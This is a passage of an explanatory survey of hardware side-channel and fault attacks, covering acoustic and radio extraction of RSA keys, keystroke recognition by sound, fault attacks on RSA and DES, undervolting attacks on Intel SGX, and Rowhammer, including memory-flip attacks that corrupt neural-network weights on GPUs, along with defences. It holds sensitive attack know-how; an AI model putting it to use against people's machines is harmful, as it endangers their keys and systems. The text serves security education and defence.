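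To recover a key's bits from the laptop's sound, the attacker chooses the messages that the laptop decrypts. The method resembles Brumley and Boneh's search for a prime. Suppose the attacker knows that a secret prime has eight bits and begins with 10, and wants the third bit. They send 10011111, or 159, which consists of the known bits, then a 0, then all ones. If the third bit is 1, the prime is larger than 159, so dividing 159 by it leaves a remainder of 159, with its long run of ones. If the third bit is 0, the prime could be 149, which would leave a remainder of 10, or 00001010.

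With numbers as large as those in real keys, that second kind of remainder looks random. GnuPG then multiplies by the number repeatedly, and its multiplication routine follows a different pattern of operations for a regular number than for a random-looking one. One secret bit therefore changes the pitch of the sound during a large part of the decryption. In one of the researchers' recordings, the strongest tone was at 35.2 kilohertz for a 0 and 38.1 kilohertz for a 1. The attacker uses a new message to find the next bit. As in Brumley and Boneh's attack, half of the prime's bits are enough.

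An attacker could trigger decryption by sending the victim encrypted emails, because Enigmail, an add-on for the Thunderbird email program, automatically decrypted incoming mail. The attack worked from four metres with a sensitive parabolic microphone and from 30 centimetres with an ordinary mobile phone. Fan noise mattered little because it is mostly below 10 kilohertz, where the attacker can filter it out.

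The full attack worked only on some machines and against one program, GnuPG, whose code the researchers had analysed closely. GnuPG's developers released a fix on the day the work became public, although an eavesdropper could still tell some keys apart. The fix relied on blinding, which Kocher had devised to defend against timing attacks. Programs that already used blinding appeared less vulnerable to the acoustic attack.

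The researchers had shown preliminary results at a conference in 2004, with the computer's case open and the microphone 20 centimetres away. Extracting a key took them nine more years. Genkin, Shamir and Tromer presented the peer-reviewed version, *RSA Key Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Acoustic Cryptanalysis*, in 2014. That year they also showed that an attacker could read similar signals from the electric potential of a laptop's case by touching it. In 2015 they showed that an attacker with a cheap radio receiver could extract keys from newer encryption code within seconds.

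### Keystrokes by ear

A password is usually typed before any encryption protects it, and each key makes a slightly different sound. In *Keyboard Acoustic Emanations* (2004), Dmitri Asonov and Rakesh Agrawal of IBM trained a neural network on labelled recordings of about a hundred presses of each of 30 keys. The network then identified roughly 80% of new presses on the same keyboard, but its accuracy fell sharply on another keyboard of the same model. An attacker would therefore need time alone with the victim's keyboard, or a recording of the victim typing a known text.

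Li Zhuang, Feng Zhou and Doug Tygar removed that requirement a year later, in *Keyboard Acoustic Emanations Revisited*. Their program took a ten-minute recording of somebody typing English and grouped the keystrokes that sounded alike. The groups weren't yet matched to letters, but the program could guess the text because some letters are much more common in English than others, and some rarely follow one another. It then used its best guesses as labels to train a better recognizer, and repeated the process. It recovered up to 96% of the characters.

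The trained recognizer could then attack passwords, which follow no such patterns. It found 80% of random ten-letter passwords within 75 guesses. The attack still depends on the victim's own keyboard, but the victim's normal typing provides the training data. The attacker must record enough of this typing, and it must be in a language whose statistics they know.

In 2023 Joshua Harrison, Ehsan Toreini and Maryam Mehrnezhad published a deep-learning version of the attack that identifies keystrokes by their sound, and it received wide press coverage. They pressed each of 36 keys on a MacBook Pro 25 times and trained an image-recognition network on pictures of the sounds. The network identified 95% of presses recorded by a phone 17 centimetres away and 93% of those recorded through Zoom. If errors are independent, the chance of getting a ten-character password right at the first attempt is 60%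 from the phone recording and 48% from the Zoom recording.

These figures come from training and testing on one laptop, so, like Asonov and Agrawal's result, they are weak evidence that the attack would work on a stranger's machine. The researchers argue that an attacker could train on another laptop of the same model because it has the same keyboard, but they didn't measure the headline accuracy that way. The test also didn't involve anyone typing normal text at speed. Seyyed Ali Ayati and colleagues (2025) used language models to correct letters misidentified in noisy recordings, which should help with sentences but hardly at all with a random password.

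### Newer receivers and newer targets

Video cables still leak their signals after several generations of new cable standards. In Deep-TEMPEST (2024), researchers at Uruguay's University of the Republic picked up emissions from HDMI, the current standard for connecting monitors, using a software-defined radio, which leaves most of the signal processing to a computer. A neural network then cleaned up the image, reducing the share of misread characters by more than 60 percentage points compared with earlier freely available software. The network could learn what leaked text looks like, so the improvement did not require a better antenna or cable.

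Arifu Onishi and colleagues (2025) found a leak in the digital microphones built into laptops and smart speakers. The microphones turn sound into a rapid stream of pulses, and the radio emissions from the pulses retain the speech. An attacker could recover it with an ordinary FM receiver from up to two metres away, even through a concrete wall 25 centimetres thick, without installing anything on the laptop.

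Other researchers have targeted neural networks. In *BarraCUDA* (2025), Péter Horváth and colleagues used a probe close to the chip to recover a network's parameters from the electromagnetic emissions of small Nvidia processors. In 2026 Rui Xiao and colleagues inferred the architecture of networks from the emissions of graphics cards several metres away. An architecture is a network's layout without its learned values, so this longer-range attack revealed much less than *BarraCUDA*. Close probes also remain the stronger tool against cryptography. EUCLEAK, a 2024 attack, used one to extract keys from certified security chips.

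### What protection costs

Shielding is the most direct defence against radio leakage, but it is expensive because a computer can't be sealed in a metal box when people need to see the screen and reach the keyboard, and the machine needs cables and air. Van Eck estimated that adequate shielding would double or triple the price of a display. Governments and armed forces pay for shielding that meets secret emission limits. Anecdotal evidence reported by Kuhn suggests that these limits are several orders of magnitude stricter than civilian interference rules. Ordinary buyers have had little reason to pay. In *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* (2006), Kuhn knew of few published cases in which an attacker had gained anything practical from emanations.

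Shielding also protects only against the emissions its designers anticipated. Shielded enclosures let in air through metal honeycomb, which blocks radio waves but lets nearly all sound through. Genkin and colleagues recorded a computer's acoustic signal through two layers of this honeycomb. Covering it with a sheet of cardboard blocked the signal, but would also block the ventilation.

Keeping eavesdroppers at a distance is a cheaper defense. Doubling the distance cuts the received power to about a quarter in open space, and Kuhn estimated that each plasterboard wall removes another 2 to 3 decibels. An organization that controls a large site can use this defense, but somebody in a flat or shared office can't. Adding noise offers limited protection. Interference rules prevent manufacturers from building a strong radio jammer into a display, and van Eck found that a room full of terminals gave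 little cover, because each one radiates most strongly at its own frequencies and an eavesdropper can tune in to a single terminal.

Van Eck proposed changing the signal, which would cost even less, about $20 per terminal. The screen would draw its lines in a secret order that kept changing. He relied on the enormous number of possible orders, but neighbouring lines of a picture look alike, and in 1998 Kuhn used that similarity to reassemble pay-television pictures whose lines had been shuffled. Van Eck recommended the method only for low and medium security.

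Kuhn's software defence fills the least significant bits of each pixel's colour with random values. The user barely sees them, but they produce a jamming signal that repeats with every frame, as the text does, so an eavesdropper can't remove it by averaging frames. The computer must choose new random bits each time it places a character on the screen. If it saves time by reusing a stored image of each letter, every "e" gets the same random pattern, and the letters become easier to tell apart. Kuhn also tried pairs of colours that should have looked identical to an eavesdropper. Some did at 350 megahertz, but at 285 megahertz the text became readable again.

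For cryptography, Genkin and colleagues favour changing the algorithm, as GnuPG did, rather than the hardware. They argue that hardware designers would have to suppress every emission from every computation, including the many that involve no secret, and that an attacker can amplify whatever remains by choosing the input. If the algorithm's large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on the key, a microphone records nothing useful. This argument is good for keys, which only a small amount of code handles, but much weaker for screens and keyboards, where the secret itself has to pass through the hardware in readable form. For typing, the practical measures are muting the microphone during calls and letting a password manager fill in passwords.

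### Signals from planted software

Press reports often group these attacks with a different kind of research, in which software already on an isolated computer deliberately sends data out. Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University has demonstrated many such methods. In RAMBO (2024), malicious software produces radio signals by controlling its own memory accesses, sending up to about 1,000 bits a second. In SmartAttack (2025), malicious software plays near-ultrasonic tones through the computer's speaker to a smartwatch more than six metres away, sending up to 50 bits a second, which is fast enough to send a 4,096-bit key in about 82 seconds.

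The physics is the same, but the attacker must first have broken into the machine, which has happened to isolated computers through infected USB drives, for instance. The signalling is then a way to get data out of a compromised system. The planted program can also help the receiver by sending slowly, repeating the data, adding error correction and choosing the strongest available emission. A range that Guri achieves with such a program therefore doesn't show that an attacker could read a key from an unmodified computer at the same distance.

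In some attacks on unmodified machines, the attacker also influences the emissions. The emails in the acoustic attack make the sound of GnuPG running more informative, and Kuhn found text colours that make a video cable radiate much more strongly than black on white does. Anyone who designs a web page or document could specify those colours. Both attacks use only input that the machine routinely accepts from strangers, and the machine's own software produces the leak.

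## Fault injection, from the Bellcore RSA result to software undervolting

In a fault attack, the attacker uses a machine's wrong answer to learn its secret, whereas eavesdropping leaves the computation undisturbed. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, three researchers connected with the American telephone research company Bellcore, announced the best-known example in the autumn of 1996. Their paper, *On the Importance of Checking Computations* (1996), showed that random hardware errors could expose the keys of several cryptographic schemes. The most vulnerable was RSA using the popular shortcut of computing modulo each secret prime separately.

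### One wrong half of a signature

To sign the message 2 with the toy key, a device computes the half-results 8 (mod 11) and 11 (mod 13), then combines them into the signature 63. If an error changes the second half-result to 5, the signature becomes 96, which is still correct modulo 11 but wrong modulo 13. Anyone who checks it gets 96^7 mod 143 = 112 instead of 2 and rejects it.

They can also use it to find the primes. The half-result modulo 11 was correct, so 112 and 2 leave the same remainder on division by 11. Their difference is a multiple of 11 but not of 13, and therefore

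gcd(112 − 2, 143) = 11,

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. Euclid's ancient method finds the gcd of two 300-digit numbers almost instantly, even when nobody can factor either of them. The kind of error doesn't matter, as long as it spoils only one half.

The Bellcore version of the attack compared a faulty signature with a correct one on the same message. Their difference, 96 − 63 = 33, also shares the factor 11 with the modulus 143. Arjen Lenstra noticed that the attack needs only the faulty signature and the message. *On the Importance of Checking Cryptographic Protocols for Faults* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 1997) cites his memo, dated 28 September 1996.

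RSA is harder to attack when the device doesn't use the Chinese remainder theorem shortcut. In *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations*, the expanded version of their paper, Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton (2001) estimate that the attack needs about 1,000 faulty signatures for a 1,024-bit modulus. They assume that the device processes the exponent from its last bit to its first, and that a fault flips one bit of the intermediate result. The attacker guesses a few leading bits of the exponent, calculates the error the flipped bit would have caused in the final signature, and removes it. If the corrected signature verifies with the public key, the guess was right.

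Designers had some warning from FIPS 140-1, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware, which suggested that faults might compromise a device and prescribed self-tests. Its drafters did not know how little it would take to compromise one. Boneh and colleagues considered the self-tests insufficient because a device can pass one and then make an error on the next signature.

### Keys from machines that failed by themselves

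The error can also be accidental. Boneh and colleagues considered flaws such as the division bug in Intel's Pentium processor, as well as random glitches from heat or static electricity. A single bad calculation could expose the signing key of a certificate authority, which vouches for the identity of websites.

*Passive SSH Key Compromise via Lattices* (Ryan, He and colleagues, 2023) found this happening on the Internet in SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to remote machines. An SSH server proves its identity at the start of each connection by signing data that includes a secret known only to the server and the client. Experts had believed that Lenstra's method wouldn't work here because an eavesdropper doesn't know the full message. The paper showed that it can still work for the signature formats in common use.

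The signed number consists of a short digest of the data surrounded by fixed padding, so the eavesdropper already knows most of it. Suppose the eavesdropper sees the faulty toy signature 96, computes 112 from it, and knows only that the message lies between 0 and 7. Of the eight candidates, only 2 leaves a number that shares a factor with 143 when subtracted from 112. A real digest has far too many possible values to try one by one, but it is so small compared with the modulus that a technique called lattice reduction can find it.

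Ryan and colleagues recovered 189 keys by watching real traffic, and notified Cisco, Zyxel, Hillstone Networks and Mocana, whose products had produced the errors. Schneier (2023), in *New SSH Vulnerability*, quotes press figures of 3.2 billion signatures examined, of which roughly 1 billion used RSA. About one in a million of those RSA signatures exposed a key, though a failing machine can expose the same key many times. An eavesdropper who records enough connections can still eventually recover a key.

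The remedy was to have the device check each signature before releasing it, as the Bellcore researchers had recommended 27 years earlier. This check is quick with the usual small public exponent, and Adi Shamir devised an alternative for larger ones. The device picks a small random number *r*, does the two half-calculations modulo *p* × *r* and *q* × *r*, and confirms that both results leave the same remainder when divided by *r*. With the toy key and *r* = 5, the results are 8 modulo 55 and 63 modulo 65, which both leave a remainder of 3. If *r* has 32 bits, an error in either half will almost certainly make the remainders differ, but the test misses errors made while combining the halves.

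Checking the output doesn't help if the data changed before the calculation began. Boneh and colleagues also attacked login protocols in which a device stores a random number and waits for a challenge. If a bit of that number flips during the wait, the device calculates correctly from the wrong number, and its reply leaks information about the key. They recommended adding error-detecting bits to memory as well as checking the output. An attacker who can time a fault precisely may also be able to use a second one to disrupt the output check.

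### Differential fault analysis

The RSA attack depends on the algebra of remainders, which ciphers such as DES don't use. Boneh said publicly that attacking those ciphers would require a different algorithm. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir presented one that same autumn in *Research Announcement* and published the full paper in 1997. They called the attack differential fault analysis and argued that it applied to almost any secret-key cipher.

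The attacker has the device encrypt the same message twice and disturbs one run near its end. In the last round of DES, the device mixes each group of six key bits with some data and looks up the result in a small table. The attacker compares the correct and faulty ciphertexts to learn how the table's input and output changed. Only some values of the six key bits are compatible with both changes, and further faults rule out more values until one is left. The fault has to come late because an error in an early round spreads through the whole block, and the attacker then learns little from the comparison.

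Biham and Shamir's attack on DES needed fewer than 200 ciphertexts and didn't require knowing the messages. Essentially the same attack breaks Triple DES, which applies DES three times with a 168-bit key, using about the same number of ciphertexts.

Both results assumed errors that were easy to analyse in theory, such as a single flipped bit. In 1996, Anderson and Kuhn's *Improved Differential Fault Analysis* showed how to break DES with fewer than ten ciphertexts, using a kind of fault that attackers had already produced in real smartcards. Boneh and colleagues still called their own attacks "currently theoretical" in 2001, and thought that the tamper sensors in smartcards would probably make useful faults too expensive.

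### How to make a chip err

A processor keeps intermediate values in memory elements called flip-flops and passes them from one to the next through logic circuits. At each tick of the clock, every flip-flop stores whatever is at its input. Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo (2017), in *CLKscrew*, give the condition for this to work:

*T*_clk ≥ *T*_FF + *T*_path + *T*_setup + *K*.

Here *T*_clk is the time between ticks, *T*_path is the longest delay through the logic, *T*_setup and *T*_FF are how long a flip-flop needs a steady input before and after the tick, respectively, and *K* is a constant of the design. At 2 gigahertz the ticks are 500 picoseconds apart, so the chip works if the right-hand side adds up to 480 picoseconds. If someone raises the clock to 2.2 gigahertz, the ticks come every 455 picoseconds and the new value arrives too late, so the flip-flop stores an old one. Lowering the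 voltage has the same effect because it slows the circuits. If the right-hand side grows to 510 picoseconds, the chip makes errors at its normal speed.

Attackers with physical access to a device can therefore insert an extra clock tick or briefly drop the supply voltage, and hobbyists have used such glitches on games consoles. A laser aimed at the bare chip switches individual transistors, which gives much finer control over where the error occurs. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil induces currents in the chip's wiring, often without the package being opened. All of these methods require the attacker to have the device, and manufacturers responded with sensors, hardened coatings and hard-to-reach connections.

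### Faults without touching the device

A power-saving feature made fault injection possible without physical access. Since the 1990s, processors have adjusted their frequency and voltage to match their workload. Manufacturers let the operating system control these settings because it has the best information about how busy the machine is.

Tang and colleagues used them to attack a Nexus 6 phone. Its processor contains TrustZone, a protected environment designed by Arm that keeps secrets from the rest of the phone, including the operating system. The phone's advertised top speed was 2.65 gigahertz, but a malicious driver in the operating system could push the processor beyond its recommended limits. Each core had its own clock, so the attacker could disturb the core running the protected code while the attacking program ran safely on another. The researchers extracted AES keys from TrustZone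 and made it accept a program they had signed themselves.

The attacker must already control the operating system, which is difficult to achieve, but TrustZone is meant to withstand a hostile operating system. The researchers stress that the cause was neither a hardware bug nor a software bug. The engineers who designed power management were focused on battery life and heat, and were rarely asked to consider security.

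### Why SGX enclaves were exposed

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) are designed to protect programs more strongly than most protected environments do. A program can run in an enclave, a region that even the operating system can't read or alter, and the processor encrypts and authenticates the enclave's contents in main memory. If someone flips bits in that memory, for example with Rowhammer, the integrity check fails and the machine halts.

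Murdock, Oswald and colleagues, in *Plundervolt*, got round this in 2019 by causing errors in the processor itself. An undocumented control register lets the operating system lower the processor's voltage in steps of about a millivolt, and the setting stays in force when an enclave starts running. Intel had designed the enclave's memory protection to withstand a hostile operating system, but the operating system still controlled the voltage on which every calculation depended. Lowering it too far caused errors inside the processor before the results reached memory, so the memory protection encrypted and authenticated the wrong values.

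Lowering the voltage by 100 to 260 millivolts was usually enough to cause errors without crashing the machine. In the tests, multiplications failed but additions never did, probably because multiplication circuits have longer paths. In the first attempt on RSA, the researchers lowered the voltage for the whole calculation and learned nothing, presumably because both halves were wrong. When they instead restored the normal voltage a third of the way through, one faulty result gave them the full 2,048-bit key by the 1996 method. A differential fault attack on AES took a couple of minutes.

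Ordinary programs were vulnerable too. In a demonstration enclave, a program looked up an entry in a table of about 530,000 approved software authors by multiplying the entry's position by the size of each entry. An error in the multiplication sent the lookup outside the enclave, to memory where the attacker had placed a fake entry. The program had no bug, so neither careful coding nor fault-resistant cryptography would have prevented the attack.

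In *V0LTpwn* (2019), Zijo Kenjar and colleagues independently found much the same weakness, also using software-controlled faults to break the integrity of SGX.

### Locked controls and a return to hardware

Intel responded with an update that let manufacturers disable the voltage control. An enclave uses a process called attestation to prove to a remote user that it is running on a genuine, correctly configured machine, and Intel changed this process so that users could also learn whether the control was off.

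Less drastic fixes had problems. Restricting the control to safe voltages is difficult because the lowest safe voltage depends on frequency, temperature and age, and varies between chips of the same model. Restoring the voltage whenever an enclave starts doesn't stop another core from lowering it again, since all the cores share one supply.

A more promising defence is to run every enclave calculation twice and stop if the results differ. This fails only if both copies go wrong in the same way. Lowering the voltage of one chip by 146 millivolts produced an error about once in 500,000 multiplications. Two in a row would fail about once in 250 billion attempts if errors were independent, but they may not be, because both calculations run during the same voltage dip, and Murdock and colleagues found that a given multiplication often fails in exactly the same way each time. In *VoltPillager*,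 Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues (2020) thought identical errors in neighbouring instructions highly unlikely in practice, but they called for further study.

Chen and colleagues showed that locking the software voltage control left the hardware route open. The processor requests its voltage from a separate regulator chip over a short set of wires, and nothing authenticates the messages. Murdock and colleagues had warned about this. Chen and colleagues attached a device costing about $30 to two of the wires and sent the regulator their own commands. On a fully patched machine, they recovered an RSA key from an enclave. They also attacked an unmodified Microsoft sample program that encrypts files. Inducing a usable fault took less than 15 seconds, and working out the AES key took about two more minutes.

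Authenticating the messages wouldn't be enough, because an attacker with the machine open could replace the regulator. The processor could monitor its own voltage, but it would need faster sensors, like those in smartcards, because the existing ones take a reading about once a millisecond and the dips lasted only tens of microseconds.

Intel declined to address the attack, replying that opening the case and tampering with the hardware was "out of scope for SGX threat model". But Microsoft was advertising SGX as protection against malicious insiders at a cloud company, and many researchers had designed systems that relied on it to withstand a dishonest cloud operator, who could open the case. Excluding physical attacks was defensible for a laptop that stays with its owner, but it left out one of the main adversaries that cloud customers were buying protection against.

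The same dispute arose again in 2025 over Battering RAM, a $50 device that Jesse De Meulemeester and colleagues placed between a server's processor and its memory. The device behaves normally while the machine starts up, then silently redirects memory accesses, which let the researchers read and alter data in SGX enclaves. Strictly speaking, it corrupts addresses rather than calculations. It also broke the attestation of AMD's equivalent technology. Intel and AMD again replied that physical attacks were out of scope.

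## Rowhammer and the failure of memory isolation

An attacker must control the operating system to undervolt an enclave, but needs only to run an ordinary program to use Rowhammer. Rowhammer can flip bits in memory that belongs to other programs or to the operating system itself.

### How memory chips store a bit

A DRAM cell stores one bit using a capacitor, which holds electric charge, and a transistor, which acts as a switch. A charged capacitor stands for 1 in some cells and for 0 in others. The cells form rows, and a single wire, the wordline, controls all the switches in a row. A bank contains tens of thousands of rows, only one of which can be open at a time.

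The memory controller has to open a whole row of memory to read one byte. It raises the voltage on the wordline, and every cell in the row releases its charge into a row buffer, which senses the values and immediately writes them back. Further reads from the same row come from the buffer. The controller has to close the row before it can open another in the same bank.

Capacitors leak, so a cell that isn't refreshed eventually loses its bit. The standard for DDR3, the memory generation of the early 2010s, guarantees that a cell will hold its charge for 64 milliseconds, and the controller refreshes every row once in that time. Refreshing a row is electrically the same as opening it.

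Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, found that repeatedly raising and lowering the voltage on a wordline makes some cells in the neighbouring rows leak charge much faster than usual. A row can open and close about once every 55 nanoseconds, which allows more than a million repetitions in the 64 milliseconds between refreshes. A susceptible neighbouring cell can lose its bit in that time.

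Nobody has fully explained the physics of Rowhammer, so the only way to find out how much hammering a chip can withstand is to test it. Kim and colleagues suggested three possible causes, including electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring wordlines. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) still found inconsistencies between the physical models and measurements on real chips.

### Reading one address changes another

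An operating system keeps programs apart by controlling which addresses each may read and write. This protects their data only if reading changes nothing and writing changes only the address written to, and Rowhammer violates both conditions.

To show this, Kim and colleagues used a program that alternately reads two addresses in different rows of the same bank, so the controller has to keep closing one row and opening the other. After each read, the program removes the data from the processor's cache, which forces the next read to go to DRAM. It needs no special privileges and never writes to memory. On one Intel machine, hammering every row of a 2-gigabyte module flipped 22,871 bits over two runs. A control program that read only one address flipped none, because its row stayed open.

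The researchers then tested 129 modules from three major manufacturers and induced errors in 110 of them. Most of the 19 modules without errors were among the oldest. Almost every module made after a certain date was vulnerable, including all those from 2012 and 2013. That date varied by manufacturer, from mid-2010 to September 2011, and coincided with new chip versions, so the likely cause was a move to smaller cells packed closer together. In the worst case, opening a row 139,000 times within one refresh interval was enough to flip a bit.

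Manufacturers had long known that memory cells could disturb each other, and they screened for it. But one published factory test writes to each cell only a thousand times, less than 1% of the 139,000 row openings that the most sensitive module withstood. Screening for unusually leaky cells would not have helped either. In one module, Kim and colleagues found nearly a million cells that lost their charge early when left alone, and only 700 of these were vulnerable to hammering.

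### From a flipped bit to control of the machine

Kim and colleagues thought an attacker might be able to hijack a computer this way, but left the attempt to others. Most people went on treating Rowhammer as a reliability problem, according to the abstract of the Black Hat talk *Exploiting the DRAM Rowhammer Bug to Gain Kernel Privileges* (2015). An attacker can't choose which cells are weak, and a bit flip in a random place will usually crash something or go unnoticed.

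Seaborn and Dullien (2015), on the blog of Google's Project Zero security team, described attacks that rely on the same cells tending to flip every time. In Kim and colleagues' tests, more than 70% of the vulnerable cells failed in all ten rounds. An attacker can therefore hammer their own memory first, find a cell that flips in a useful position, and then get the operating system to put something valuable there.

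Seaborn and Dullien chose to attack page tables, which map the addresses a program uses to physical memory. Each entry contains the number of a 4-kilobyte physical page. The operating system doesn't let a program write to its own page tables, because the program could then give itself access to any page in the machine. But the tables are stored in DRAM, so Rowhammer can flip bits in them.

Suppose an entry points the attacker's program to page 5 (101 in binary). If the middle bit flips, the entry points to page 7 (111) instead. The attacker wants page 7 to contain one of their own page tables, and makes this likely by filling most of the memory with them. To do this, the program maps the same small file at thousands of different addresses, each of which needs another page table. On the researchers' test machine, filling 3 gigabytes took about three seconds. The program also releases the page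 that contains the weak cell, and the operating system will probably reuse that page for a new table.

After more hammering, the program checks whether any of its addresses no longer leads to the file. If one now leads to a page table, the program can change the table's entries to reach all of physical memory. Seaborn and Dullien used this access to overwrite a system program that runs with administrator rights. Hammering the rows on both sides of the target produced more flips, and on many machines this "double-sided" hammering was the only way to flip bits in a reasonable time.

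Their second attack escaped from Native Client, a Google sandbox that inspected a program's machine code and blocked anything unsafe. Even a perfect inspection could not prevent the attack, because a flipped bit could make the code unsafe after it had passed. In the targeted instruction sequence, 13% of the possible bit flips were exploitable. Google responded by banning the cache-flushing instruction inside Native Client, but operating systems could not ban it for ordinary programs.

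### A defence that relies on chance

The obvious remedy is to refresh memory more often. Kim and colleagues calculated that the most vulnerable modules would need a refresh interval of 8.2 milliseconds instead of 64, and would then spend 11% to 35% of their time on refreshes. The controller could instead count how often each row opens and refresh only the rows in danger, but a system has millions of rows, and a counter for each seemed to require too much hardware.

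They proposed PARA (probabilistic adjacent row activation) instead, which counts nothing. Each time a row closes, the controller refreshes one of its two neighbours with a small probability *p*, choosing between them at random. A particular neighbour therefore gets a refresh with probability *p*/2. The chance that it gets none during *T* openings is

(1 − *p*/2)^*T*.

With *p* = 0.001 and *T* = 50,000, this comes to about 1 in 70 billion. If an attacker hammered for a year, starting again in every 64-millisecond interval, the chance of an error would be 0.7%. The margin looked large, since even the worst module needed 139,000 openings, not 50,000. In simulations with *p* five times higher, PARA slowed programs by 0.2% on average.

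But the number of openings needed to flip a bit has fallen as cells have shrunk. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests that put it at 10,000 for DDR4, the generation after DDR3, and 4,800 for LPDDR4, which phones use. At *T* = 5,000, the chance that PARA misses a victim row is about 8%, because *T* is an exponent and dividing it by ten replaces the chance of failure with its tenth root. Since 5,000 openings take less than 0.3 milliseconds, an attacker can make more than 200 attempts in a single refresh interval, which makes a flip practically certain.

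The formula remained correct as the chips changed. Raising *p* to 0.01 would bring the chance at 5,000 openings back down to about 1 in 70 billion, but would also require ten times as many extra refreshes. PARA can therefore be repaired, as long as someone keeps measuring new chips and adjusting *p*. A controller built in 2014 with *p* fixed at 0.001 would have been safe with the memory of its day but unsafe with later memory. PARA also requires the controller to know which rows are physically adjacent, which Kim and colleagues had to ask manufacturers to disclose.

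### Target row refresh

From DDR4 onwards, manufacturers relied on target row refresh (TRR), which they built into the memory chips and kept secret. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes TRR as using a limited number of counters to track a few frequently opened rows. When a count gets too high, the chip refreshes the neighbouring rows.

In 2020, an attack called TRRespass hammered more rows at once than the counters could track. If a chip can track four rows and the attacker hammers twelve, at least eight are missed. Some of the extra rows are decoys that occupy the counters so that the real targets go uncounted.

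In Half-Double, an attack Google researchers announced in 2021, the attacker mostly hammers a row two places away from the victim and only occasionally accesses the row in between. TRR makes this worse, because refreshing the row in between also opens it, right next to the victim. In 2014, Kim and colleagues had considered whether hammering could affect rows beyond the immediate neighbours, and thought it unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

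TRR samples open rows only at certain moments, and Blacksmith, also from 2021, exploited this. It varies when and how often it opens each row, so that decoys are active when TRR is sampling and the real targets get most of the hammering in between. This worked on more devices than TRRespass, which opened all its rows equally often.

DDR5 resisted these methods for a time. Its version of TRR has fewer blind spots, and they are spread over so many refresh intervals that an attacker has to stay synchronized with thousands of refreshes. *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026), an attack made public in September 2025, detects a missed refresh and corrects its pattern while running. It flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 devices tested and gained full control of a computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds. SecurityWeek notes that all 15 came from one manufacturer, SK Hynix, so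 the result doesn't show whether other manufacturers' DDR5 is vulnerable.

The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that memory chips already in use cannot be updated. They recommended tripling the refresh rate, which stopped the Phoenix attack on their test machines. SecurityWeek reported that this slowed the machines by 8.4%.

PARA and TRR fail in different ways. An attacker who knows exactly how PARA works still can't predict the next coin flip, but Google found that an analyst who understands TRR can design a pattern to get round it. Keeping TRR's design secret made its blind spots harder for outsiders to find but didn't remove them. Google helped to define a successor, PRAC (per-row activation counting), which counts how often every row is opened. The industry has approved the standard, but Google says that current DDR5 systems don't support it.

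Counting how often a row is opened may not be enough either. In RowPress, which Haocong Luo and colleagues published in 2023, the attacker keeps a row open for a long time instead of opening it as often as possible. *PuDHammer* (2025) treats RowPress as a second form of the same problem, in which the time a row stays open matters as well as the number of times it is opened. In 2014, Kim and colleagues opened a row once, read from it many times and then closed it, and saw no errors in the three modules they tried. They reasonably concluded from these tests that repeated opening and closing caused the disturbance, but a defence built on that conclusion would underestimate an attacker who opens a row fewer times and holds it open for longer.

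### Attacks on error-correcting memory

Servers usually have memory with error-correcting codes (ECC), which store extra check bits alongside the data. The common kind can correct one wrong bit in a 64-bit word and detect two. With three or more, it may fail to detect the error or change the word to another wrong value.

Error-correcting codes (ECC) that repair one flipped bit per word are suited to random errors, such as those caused by cosmic rays, which very rarely flip two bits in the same word. Hammering produces far more flips, and the attacker can continue until a word contains several. In their most vulnerable module, Kim and colleagues found 9.7 million words with one flipped bit, 181,856 with two, 2,248 with three and 18 with four. ECC would have corrected about 98% of these words, but an attacker needs only one of the rest.

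In 2019, Lucian Cojocar and colleagues showed that Rowhammer could get past error-correcting (ECC) memory on DDR3 servers. Correcting an error takes noticeably longer than an ordinary read, so they used timing to locate single bit flips safely, then combined several in one word. The Hacker News describes ECC.fail, from 2025, as the first complete attack on DDR4 servers with ECC. DDR5 chips have built-in error correction, but it didn't stop the Phoenix attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities*.

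According to Google, encrypting memory doesn't stop Rowhammer by itself, because the processor will decrypt altered data without detecting the change. Encrypted memory also needs an integrity check, like the one that halts a machine when someone flips bits in SGX's protected memory. Even then, the attacker can crash the machine.

### Graphics cards

For ten years, nearly all of this research concerned the main memory attached to a computer's processor. A graphics card (GPU) has its own memory, often a type called GDDR6, which seemed harder to hammer. Nvidia's cards hide physical addresses even from privileged software. A memory access takes about 300 nanoseconds, roughly five times as long as on an ordinary processor, and the memory is refreshed more often.

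GPUHammer overcame these obstacles in 2025 by using the GPU's strength in running many threads at once. A single thread could open rows only about 100,000 times per refresh period, but parallel threads got close to the maximum of 500,000. Lin and colleagues flipped eight bits across four banks on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out.

Eight bit flips are few, but one in the right place can severely reduce a neural network's accuracy. Networks often store their learned values, or weights, as 16-bit numbers, with five bits for the exponent. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. With a single flip, the researchers reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models by between 56% and 80%. The attack works only if the attacker shares the card with the victim and ECC is off. Nvidia confirmed the problem and recommended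 switching ECC on.

In 2026, three attacks followed Seaborn and Dullien's example and targeted page tables, which GPUs keep in their own memory. Nvidia's driver initially stores these tables far from users' data, which was an obstacle for *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026). Once that region is full, the driver puts new tables among the data, and the attacker can detect this from a delay. By corrupting a page table, the researchers gained access to all of the card's memory. They stole cryptographic keys from another program and reduced a model's accuracy to zero by changing one instruction in a widely used Nvidia library.

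To take over the whole computer, an attacker must get from the card to main memory. An input–output memory management unit (IOMMU) is meant to prevent this by limiting which parts of main memory a device can reach. GPUBreach works with the IOMMU on, whereas the other two attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, gained control of the computer with it switched off. The IOMMU has to let the card write to some of the driver's own data, and the driver relied on that data being valid. By corrupting it, the attacker makes the driver write to forbidden memory locations.

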